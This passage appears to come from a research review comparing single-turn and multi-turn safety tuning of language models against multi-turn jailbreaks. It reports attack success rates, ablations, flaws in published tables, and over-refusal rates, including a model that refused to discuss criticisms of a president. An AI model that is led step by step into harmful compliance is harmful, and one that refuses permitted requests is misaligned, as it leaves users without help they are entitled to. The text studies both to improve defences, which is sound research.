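| Qwen-3.5-27B | Unknown | 55.6 | 42.8 (W-DOOR) | 29.5 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 47.1 | 58.3 | 54.7 (X-Boundary) | 34.4 |

TRACE had the lowest ASR in all 35 combinations of model and test. Scores on two benchmarks of knowledge and common sense fell by at most 1.2 points.

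The DPO column shows that ordinary single-turn tuning barely changed the ASR in conversation on the three smaller models. On Llama, five of the seven other methods raised the average slightly, from 59.9% to between 60.3% and 61.7%. On Qwen-3.6-27B, all seven raised it, from 47.1% to between 54.7% and 59.4%. It's odd that training on refusals should make a model more compliant. Fine-tuning can weaken a developer's earlier safety training, and that may have happened here, but Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

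W-DOOR's scores on the two largest models come from a reduced version of the method. Li and colleagues gave every token the same weight and left out the loss that preserves general ability, which removed most of what distinguishes W-DOOR.

TRACE did worst against the adaptive attack from *X-Teaming* (2025), which still succeeded 76.7% of the time on Qwen-3.5-9B, down from 95.0%. Across the five models, it succeeded 54.0% of the time. This is the longest test, with about 70 replies per item. If every reply carried the same independent risk, TRACE would have halved Qwen-3.5-9B's risk per reply, from 4.2% to 2.1%, but a persistent attacker would still usually succeed.

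### Which part of TRACE mattered

Li and colleagues also trained partial versions of TRACE on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version | Average ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO | 58.9 |
| DPO plus the weighted loss on safe replies | 41.3 |
| TRACE without the weighted loss on safe replies | 50.4 |
| TRACE with no credit for later tokens ($\lambda$ = 0) | 43.6 |
| TRACE with the untuned model in place of the refusal-free copy | 42.1 |
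| TRACE without the loss on rejected replies | 34.9 |
| TRACE without the drift penalty | 20.9 |
| Full TRACE | 27.1 |

The weighted loss on safe replies mattered most. Adding it to DPO cut the ASR by almost 18 points and lengthened training by only two minutes. However, the loss introduces both direct imitation of the safe reply and token weighting. Li and colleagues didn't test DPO with unweighted imitation, which would have separated the effects of the two.

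The closest comparison replaces the refusal-free copy with the untuned model. This makes every token score zero, so the weights contain no information about refusals, yet training still lowered the ASR to 42.1%. This suggests that more than half of TRACE's improvement over the untuned model came from something other than information about which words signal refusal. The estimate is rough because the substitution also causes a numerical problem in how TRACE scales its weights.

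Full TRACE reached 27.1% at $\lambda = 0.5$, but 36.2% and 37.4% at the next lower and higher values tried. The researchers chose their settings on the same tests they report, so this isolated dip is probably partly chance. Chance can't be the main explanation, though, because the other four models mostly reused the settings and all ended between 26.5% and 34.4%.

### Repeated scores in the tables

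The untuned scores that appear for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-27B probably belong to Llama, because the experiments with partial versions of TRACE use them too. Several other scores repeat as well:

- W-DOOR has the same score on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.6-27B in six of the seven multi-turn tests.
- B-DPO, Uni-DPO and X-Boundary each have the same score on Gemma-3-1B and Qwen-3.5-9B in a replayed test of human-written attacks, and again in a single-turn attack.
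- For Qwen-3.5-27B, the scores of three methods on another single-turn attack are 0.020, 0.048 and 0.015. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* gives exactly these values for the same three methods on Gemma-2-2B, a different model, and gives them as fractions instead of percentages.

Some scores also don't match a whole number of failures. Crescendo, an adaptive test, has 150 items, so five runs produce 750 outcomes, and DPO's score of 49.69% on Gemma would mean 372.7 failures. Missing items could explain this, but Li and colleagues mention them only for two other tests. On Llama, the scores for the untuned model, DPO and TRACE match 84, 97 and 47 failures out of 150. If the five runs had differed, their average failure counts would rarely all be whole numbers, so the runs were probably identical and provide no more information than one run.

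Because of these problems, we can't tell how much TRACE improved Qwen-3.5-27B. The claim that all seven other methods made Qwen-3.6-27B worse is supported by results for only six of them. TRACE's lead over the other methods on Gemma and Qwen-3.5-9B is also less certain than it looks, because some of the other methods' scores may be wrong.

TRACE's own scores show no such copying between models. The most reliable evidence is the comparison between TRACE and DPO on Llama, where the 32-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. The partial versions of TRACE also behave roughly as expected. But there are enough errors that other researchers should rerun the experiment before a developer relies on it. Li and colleagues have released their code in the supplementary material, which should make this easier.

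Repeated scores make TRACE look more sensitive to its settings than it probably is. When Li and colleagues varied the number of positions and tokens that TRACE suppresses, the average ASR was 37.6% with a limit of 5, 27.1% with 10 and 39.2% with 15. But in the rows for 5 and 15, two different tests have identical scores, so at least one of them is probably a copy. Without those two tests, the averages vary much less, at 28.4%, 25.6% and 28.8%. At a limit of 20, the average still rises to 39.9%.

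### More refusals of harmless requests

TRACE raised Llama's refusal rate on the 250 safe XSTest prompts from 5.5% to 17.2%, compared with 10.2% for DPO. Some of TRACE's advantage could therefore come from the model being more cautious overall.

Results with a weaker drift penalty suggest that caution doesn't fully explain TRACE's lower ASR. At that setting, TRACE refused 12.2% of safe prompts and had an average ASR of 31.3%, while W-DOOR refused nearly as many safe prompts (11.8%) but had an ASR of 59.3%. The strongest penalty cut TRACE's ASR to 23.6%, but the model then refused 47.5% of safe prompts.

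Li and colleagues measured these refusals on one model and only with isolated prompts, so they could have missed refusals that appear later in a conversation. In one of their published examples, a user asks for common criticisms of political leaders, gets a list, and then asks which of them people most often direct at the current president. The model refuses the second request, saying it can't help with illegal or harmful activities, "including criticisms of political leaders". The judge counts this as a successful defence, although Li and colleagues present it as over-refusal.

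### No comparison with multi-turn training

TRACE's results show that one single-turn method can work much better than others. They don't show that it works as well as training on conversations, because no method in the comparison was trained on any. *X-Boundary* describes a multi-turn defence set built for its method, with refusals to harmful multi-turn queries. Li and colleagues gave the method only the 400 isolated pairs, so its average of 60.9% on Llama doesn't measure it as designed.

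The closest outside comparison is *X-Teaming*, which fine-tuned the same Llama-3.1-8B on 14,000 conversations. The resulting model's ASR averaged 20.8% over two kinds of multi-turn attack, compared with 29.0% after training on SafeMTData, an older multi-turn dataset. TRACE's ASR of 27.1%, reached with 400 isolated pairs, falls between the two. The tests and judges differ too much to rank the methods by these numbers, but the results make it plausible that a good single-turn loss can compete with training on thousands of conversations.

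The same experiment shows that multi-turn data can fail to protect against single-turn prompts. On adversarial single-turn requests, the untuned model's ASR was 25.8%. Tuning on the 14,000 conversations lowered it to 23.7%, but tuning on SafeMTData raised it to 27.3%. He and colleagues saw a similar rise on plain requests when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on SafeMT. Other multi-turn methods, including MTSA and the MUSE-D method from *MUSE*, have transferred better to single-turn prompts.

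Researchers could use TRACE's losses in a matched experiment without changing the method, because the losses apply to each token of a reply, whatever context precedes it.

### Other tests of transfer to conversation

Before TRACE, DOOR tested whether single-turn safety training protects conversations. The table gives the ASR, in percent, in DOOR's multi-turn test.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
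|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 55.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.1 | 50.5 |
| DPO | 52.1 | 44.6 |
| DOOR | 48.9 | 52.5 |
| W-DOOR | 44.7 | 34.7 |

The rates are consistent with 94 conversations for Llama and 101 for Gemma. If those are the totals, W-DOOR prevented 7 of 49 failures on Llama, which could easily be chance, and 21 of 56 on Gemma, which probably isn't. DPO prevented none on Llama and 11 on Gemma. How well single-turn training protects later turns may therefore depend a good deal on the model.

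W-DOOR was far more effective against an attack on a single reply, in which the reply already begins with harmful text, reducing Llama's ASR from 54.7% to 3.4%. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* suggests that the multi-turn gains were small because the training data contained no conversations or long contexts. But TRACE did much better without any such data, so there may be another explanation. In the same multi-turn test, a released Llama checkpoint that another team had trained to disrupt its own internal representations of harmful content had an ASR of 21.3%. Its training data was different, however, so the method may not be the only reason for that result.

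Good results on isolated prompts don't predict much about multi-turn safety. B-DPO beat ordinary DPO in Zhao and colleagues' single-turn tests, but they ran no multi-turn ones. In Li and colleagues' comparison, B-DPO left Llama's multi-turn ASR at 61.1%, slightly above the untuned model. This was a hard test because B-DPO had 400 pairs instead of the 20,000 that Zhao and colleagues used, half of which began with a safe question.

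*MultiBreak* (2026) turned the same harmful aims into either adversarial single messages or conversations, and models failed more often in the conversations. However, the benchmark sorts its conversations by how many turns a successful attack needed, so it seems to compare conversations that had already succeeded as attacks with single messages that hadn't been selected that way. Li and colleagues cite an opposing result from Yang and colleagues (2025), who recovered much of the advantage of multi-turn attacks by varying a single-turn attack. If that holds generally, training on more varied single-turn requests might cover much of what multi-turn data does.

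*SaFeR-Steer* provides the most direct comparison of single-turn and multi-turn training, though its models also read images. Two single-turn methods raised a 3-billion-parameter model's safety score in conversation from 12.6 out of 100 to 23.8 and 26.9, while the paper's own multi-turn training raised it to 55.6. On isolated prompts, the best single-turn method raised the score from 48.3 to 73.5, and multi-turn training raised it to 81.8. Single-turn tuning thus achieved about three quarters of the multi-turn gain on isolated prompts but only a third of the gain in conversation.

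We'd expect that pattern if protection carried over only partly. But the multi-turn method also trained on safe replies from a stronger model, used reinforcement learning against an attacker that adapted to it, and was evaluated on a test that the same team had built in much the same way as its training data. The conversation score counts only turns that pass thresholds for both safety and helpfulness, so a model that gave curt refusals could score badly without doing any harm. None of the single-turn methods in that comparison used a loss like TRACE's.

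## Where the gains fail outside the training data

Most of the large gains reported for multi-turn tuning come from researchers testing their own methods, often against attacks like those that produced their training data. When another team rebuilt two of these models and tried seven attacks on each, both were safer than the untuned model, but on average they still failed on more than a third of the harmful requests. Almost all of this evidence concerns compliance with harmful requests, and none of these studies measured whether multi-turn tuning makes a chatbot less insulting in ordinary conversation.

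### Two rebuilt models under seven attacks

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Aware Reasoning for Multi-Turn Adversarial Conversation Evaluation*, rebuilt Red Queen Guard and X-Guard on Llama 3.1 8B using the data their developers published. In each attack, a language model plays a user who starts with harmless-looking messages and leads the conversation towards one of 120 harmful requests. The attacker gets several attempts at each request and only one has to succeed, which partly explains the high success rates.

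Red Queen Guard used DPO on preference pairs, while X-Guard, from the *X-Teaming* researchers, used supervised fine-tuning. Miah and colleagues trained X-Guard on 20,000 multi-turn conversations with safe replies, mixed with 10,000 general ones. The training data had no rejected replies, so X-Guard's results are evidence about multi-turn data but not about preference learning.

The table also includes STAIR, which was trained only on single-turn preference data and writes out its reasoning before answering. The first eight rows give attack success rates (ASRs) in percent. The last two give the percentage of harmless prompts that each model answered in full. PHTest, like XSTest, consists of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

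| Test | Untuned | X-Guard | Red Queen Guard | STAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8 | 58.3 | 30.8 | 44.2 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 28.3 | 20.8 | 10.0 |
| ActorAttack | 45.0 | 19.2 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| CoA | 98.3 | 79.2 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
| ICON | 86.7 | 65.0 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| FITD | 80.8 | 37.5 | 47.5 | 24.2 |
| AMA | 48.3 | 23.3 | 28.3 | 20.0 |
| Average ASR | 74.9 | 44.4 | 37.5 | 31.4 |
| PHTest, answered in full | 93.2 | 83.3 | 71.1 | 44.1 |
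| XSTest, answered in full | 92.8 | 91.6 | 86.4 | 62.0 |

Red Queen Guard halved the average attack success rate, a real gain on attacks that supplied none of its training pairs, but the rate was still far above the about 1% measured on its developers' own test. Under ICON, it failed on 96 of 120 requests, compared with 104 for the untuned model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

STAIR's column matters most for comparing single-turn with multi-turn preference tuning. STAIR had no multi-turn attack conversations in its training data, yet its ASR was lower than Red Queen Guard's on five of the seven attacks. But the comparison is far from matched, because STAIR had 50,000 training examples to Red Queen Guard's 11,200 and reasons before answering. It also answered fewer than half of the PHTest prompts in full, so some of its safety probably comes from general caution.

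With no training, a written instruction to consider the whole conversation lowered the average attack success rate to 44.0%, about the same as X-Guard. But the instruction also made the model much more cautious. The model fully answered an average of 61.1% of the harmless prompts, compared with 87.5% for X-Guard.

Miah and colleagues also calculated the effort an attacker needs per success by dividing the average effort per request by the ASR. Under X-Teaming, a successful attack on Red Queen Guard took 4.3 times as much effort as one on the untuned model. The lower ASR alone accounts for a factor of 2.9, and the rest comes from longer conversations, with failed ones counted at the maximum length. Under ICON, a success took only 1.1 times as much effort. For X-Guard, the ratio ranged from 1.6 to 3.1, so these models slow an attacker down even where they eventually fail.

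The retest isn't entirely neutral, because Miah and colleagues were comparing the older models with their own method, which is also called TRACE but is unrelated to the two methods of that name already discussed. Their model did best in the comparison, with an average ASR of 14.5%. Relative to the untuned model, its ASR was 84% lower on the five attacks that supplied its training data. The drop was smaller on the two attacks that didn't, at 75% and 60%.

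X-Guard's high ASR under X-Teaming is more surprising, since it was trained on a 14,000-conversation subset of the data that attack generated. *X-Teaming* reports 22.6% for this test in its text and 52.2% in its table, where a note attributes the higher figure to a fuller attack with up to 50 plans per request. The paper's average of 20.8% over two attacks uses the lower figure. With the higher figure, the average is 35.6%, which no longer looks better than the 27.1% that Li and colleagues reached with isolated pairs, although the tests differ.

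### SafeMTData and the attack behind it

SafeMTData shows how training data can focus on one kind of attack. It contains 1,680 multi-turn conversations with safe replies and comes from *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2024), which also introduced ActorAttack. According to the paper, fine-tuning on data from ActorAttack greatly improves robustness against such attacks, which is a narrower claim than safety in conversation generally.

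X-Teaming fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on SafeMTData. ActorAttack then succeeded against the model 21.4% of the time, and the paper's own attack, also called X-Teaming, 91.8%. The paper also reports results for Qwen2.5-7B trained on general chat data, either alone or mixed with one of the two safety datasets. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Training data | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
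|---|---|---|
| General chat only | 21.4 | 79.2 |
| General chat and SafeMTData | 8.8 | 77.4 |
| General chat and X-Guard's data | 18.2 | 40.9 |

Each dataset protected Qwen mainly against the attack used to generate it. The pattern was weaker on Llama 3.1 8B, where X-Guard's data also cut ActorAttack's success rate from 44.0% to 18.9%. Tuning on SafeMTData also lowered Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems from 70% to 33%.

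Those models learned by imitation. *X-Boundary* instead used DPO, with preference pairs made by adding a harmful reply to each SafeMTData conversation. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after tuning under three attacks, and the share of harmless PHTest prompts that the model refused. The last two models imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

| Model | ActorAttack | Red Queen | Crescendo | PHTest refusals |
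|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 58.5 → 17.5 | 25.0 → 5.0 | 34.0 → 14.0 | 13.7 → 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.0 → 38.0 | 39.5 → 12.0 | 62.0 → 24.0 | 5.6 → 32.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.0 → 44.5 | 49.5 → 19.0 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 13.0 → 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.5 → 54.5 | 63.5 → 45.0 | 36.0 → 32.0 | 4.0 → 8.7 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 83.5 → 67.0 | 58.5 → 36.5 | Not reported | 4.7 → 7.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 79.0 → 74.0 | 60.5 → 48.5 | Not reported | 2.7 → 8.7 |

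Here the training carried over to Red Queen and Crescendo attacks, although neither method supplied any of the training conversations, so an attack's novelty to the model isn't the only thing that affects whether it succeeds. X-Teaming can try many plans for the same request and revise its messages when they fail, which probably explains much of its success.

The first three models became much safer, but their refusals of harmless prompts rose by 25 to 27 points, as the last column shows. In the other three, refusals rose by 6 points or less, but ActorAttack still succeeded more than half of the time. The researchers argue that a low ASR is unreliable when a model refuses this much, and the table supports this. Supervised fine-tuning on the same conversations usually produced a lower ASR than DPO, but it caused more refusals of harmless PHTest prompts on all six models.

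Training on multi-turn pairs can also help more with isolated requests than with conversations. In the R1-distilled Llama, DPO on these pairs cut compliance with single harmful requests from 55.4% to 17.5%, a much larger drop than under either multi-turn attack.

### Adding conversations to single-turn data

*X-Boundary* also compares single-turn data with a mixture of single-turn and multi-turn data. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and added one component at a time. The experiment shows what each kind of data contributed under one training method, but it doesn't test preference tuning, because the method instead changes the model's internal representations of harmful text.

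| Training | ActorAttack | Red Queen | Crescendo | PHTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 39.5 | 62.0 | 5.6 |
| Single-turn data | 63.0 | 11.5 | 30.0 | 14.7 |
| + multi-turn data | 15.5 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 43.7 |
| + harmless borderline examples | 15.5 | 7.0 | 16.0 | 25.0 |
| + loss separating harmless from harmful | 17.5 | 7.5 | 16.0 | 15.0 |

Single-turn data accounted for most of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR) on Red Queen and Crescendo. Adding the multi-turn conversations lowered the ASR by a further 6 points on Red Queen and 18 on Crescendo, but by 47.5 points on ActorAttack, the attack from which the conversations came. How much multi-turn data appears to help therefore depends on which attack is tested.

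Training on the conversations also tripled the refusal rate on PHTest. Adding harmless borderline examples and the extra loss brought the rate back to almost exactly the single-turn level and made the model only slightly less safe. The rise in refusals may therefore come mainly from showing the model harmful conversations without enough harmless ones that look similar, so it seems avoidable when training on conversations.

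No row uses multi-turn data alone, and the second step also adds examples, so some of the 47.5 points could come from the harmful topics in SafeMTData.

### Human testers

Automated attacks also miss some weaknesses. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat window (*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*). Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, for at most 30 minutes each. The defences' developers had tested them mostly against single-turn automated attacks, and the paper doesn't describe any of the defences as trained on conversations.

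On three of the defences, people succeeded 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points more often than six automated attacks combined. On the fourth, people succeeded 70.4% of the time, while its developers had reported a 0% success rate for every automated attack they tried. About 92% of the successful attempts took more than one turn. But unlike the automated attacks, the testers were human and also used several turns, so the study can't show how much the extra turns mattered. The researchers suggest a follow-up that limits people to one message.

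The MHJ dataset contains 537 successful jailbreak conversations, which researchers have since replayed on newer models. In Li and colleagues' experiment with single-turn pairs, the untuned Llama 3.1 8B failed on 68.0% of the conversations. DPO reduced this to 62.0%, and TRACE reduced it to 22.8%. Ma and colleagues used multi-turn training data, and DPO reduced the same Llama model's failure rate from 62.0% to 53.3%. Ordinary DPO therefore helped only modestly with either kind of data. The two papers used different training sets, so the small difference between their gains is weak evidence that multi-turn data works better.

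A replay is also an easier test than a live attack, because the testers can't change their approach when the new model refuses. None of these studies had people chat live with a model tuned on multi-turn preferences. That would be the natural next step after the 2024 study, and I expect it would find more failures than the replays do.

### Conversations longer than the training data

SafeMTData's conversations average about five turns. X-Teaming varied the length of its attack on the Llama 3 8B model trained on this data, and the attack success rate rose from 19.5% with two turns to 92.7% with eight, then fell to 87.8% with ten. These percentages are consistent with a test of 41 requests, in which case the eight-turn and ten-turn results differ by only two requests.

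We'd expect some of the rise simply because the model has more turns in which to fail. If it had the same chance of failing at every turn, 19.5% over two turns would imply 58% over eight, but the measured rate was much higher. But two turns also leave little room for an attack that works gradually, and successful attacks took about four turns on average.

The experiment doesn't include the untuned model's attack success rate at each conversation length, so we can't tell whether protection wears off beyond the training length. If both models' rates rose together, the attack would be getting stronger while the tuning still worked. *MultiBreak* also reports higher attack success in longer conversations, up to six turns, on models that weren't chosen for their multi-turn tuning, so a rise alone isn't evidence that the training failed.

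None of these experiments tests conversations of 50 or 100 turns with users who aren't attacking the model. In conversations that long, the early turns may be thousands of tokens back, and a model tuned on five-turn histories has had no preference training on similar inputs.

### Other languages

The clearest evidence on other languages comes from *MUSE*'s test of translated requests, in which multi-turn training helped Llama 3 8B but not Qwen2.5-7B. MUSE's developers ran this test themselves, and each request was a single message. Miah and colleagues used only English attacks, and Li, Han and colleagues used only native English speakers as testers.

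None of these studies tests a full conversation in another language, or one that switches languages halfway through. A switch would be worth testing because the model would have to connect a Spanish message with what the user wrote earlier in English. Training on English toxicity pairs transfers well to other languages, which gives some reason for optimism about insults, but those pairs were single-turn.

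### Later fine-tuning on harmless data

Companies often fine-tune an open model again, for example on customer service chats. This could undo some of the safety training even if the new data is harmless. In mGPT, DPO only made the neurons that promote toxic words less active, so further fine-tuning could plausibly reactivate them.

The retests and method papers discussed so far don't include this experiment for a model tuned on multi-turn preferences. The nearest result comes from Li and colleagues, who added 400 harmless instruction examples during safety training to preserve the model's general abilities. TRACE's average multi-turn ASR was 20.9% without these examples or the drift penalty, and 36.5% with the examples but no penalty. *X-Boundary* similarly reports that adding more harmless borderline examples reduced refusals but sharply increased the ASR.

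Both results come from harmless data used alongside the safety data. Fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards could be worse, because nothing in the new data would reward the model for staying safe. It could also have little effect if the training is short. A developer could test this by fine-tuning a single-turn-tuned model and a multi-turn-tuned model on the same harmless chats, then repeating the original safety tests on both. The result could change which method is preferable, since a small advantage at release matters little if the first round of fine-tuning removes it.

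### Harmless conversations on sensitive subjects

Most of the over-refusal tests in these papers use isolated prompts, so they can miss refusals that depend on earlier turns. These include the test for Li and colleagues' TRACE and the one by Miah and colleagues, who used 2,077 prompts from PHTest and 250 from XSTest.

Many attacks move from general questions to specific ones, so a model trained on attack conversations could learn to treat that shift as a warning sign. But a worried parent might make the same shift over ten messages, asking reasonable questions about teenage drug use in general and then about particular substances and doses.

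One of Li, Han and colleagues' testers described a related problem in which a defended model sometimes refused harmless questions, especially after it had refused a harmful one, and was very hard to get to cooperate again. This is only one tester's impression, and the defence wasn't multi-turn preference tuning. But a test that starts a new conversation for every prompt couldn't detect this effect of earlier refusals.

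Miah and colleagues tried to prevent such refusals by training on 600 harmless conversations about sensitive subjects. They built each conversation by taking a borderline question and writing up to three exchanges that led to it. The tuned model answered isolated harmless prompts about as often as the untuned one. By the seventh turn, it also flagged signs of manipulation in 85% of attack turns, while flagging almost no turns in harmless conversations. This is encouraging, but the paper describes those harmless conversations as fully benign and treats sensitive prompts as a separate setting, so it is still unknown how often the model would refuse the worried parent's tenth question.

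Emotional users may be another difficult case. Expressions of distress, urgency or guilt count as signs of manipulation when they seem meant to weaken the model's caution. The instructions exclude distress that only provides context, but it may be hard to tell the two apart in an upset person's messages.

### Rude users and hostile discussions

We can probably infer little from any of these gains about toxicity in ordinary conversation. A user might get a wrong train time from a chatbot, call it useless, and keep insulting it for the next six messages. The chatbot has no harmful request to refuse. We'd want to know whether it becomes sarcastic or insulting by the fifth reply, and whether it still finds the right train.

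Attack conversations give a model little training in how to answer an insult. A model could learn to refuse every harmful plan in Red Queen Guard's pairs without learning this. If it responded to an angry train passenger with a refusal, a toxicity classifier would give the reply a good score, even though the reply wouldn't help the passenger get a train.

The closest material to toxic dialogue in the multi-turn tests is the harassment and bullying category of HarmBench, from which Li, Han and colleagues took their requests. They found that automated attacks had more difficulty obtaining this content than human testers did, so automated tests may understate how easily a model can be led to write abuse. Even so, writing a bullying message on request is harmful compliance, which differs from insulting the user.

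Anthropic's 2022 preference data covered hostile exchanges more directly than the newer attack datasets do, but Bai and colleagues didn't report toxicity scores for each turn. Li, Yong and Bach scored only continuations of single passages. None of these studies measures toxicity turn by turn in ordinary chats after preference tuning, and none compares training on single-turn pairs with training on multi-turn pairs. Such work may exist, but the well-known safety benchmarks don't include it.

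Because toxicity is rare in ordinary chat, the comparison would also need a large sample. If 0.5% of conversations contained a toxic reply after single-turn tuning and 0.25% did after multi-turn tuning, a study would need about 9,400 conversations per arm, by the same formula as before, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The multi-turn attack tests in these studies typically have a few hundred items or fewer.

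Classifier errors would be an even bigger obstacle. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless replies, independently at each turn, it would flag nearly 5% of harmless ten-turn conversations, about ten times the true rate in the example. People would have to check the flagged replies, and also a sample of the others, because the classifier would probably miss a remark like the one about the seaside.

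Researchers could test this with less work by starting with conversations that have already turned hostile. They could replay the same angry messages to both models, let each model write its own replies, and score every reply for toxicity and usefulness. This would show whether multi-turn tuning helps in the conversations where a history of hostility is most likely to matter, but it wouldn't estimate how often chatbots insult people in everyday use.
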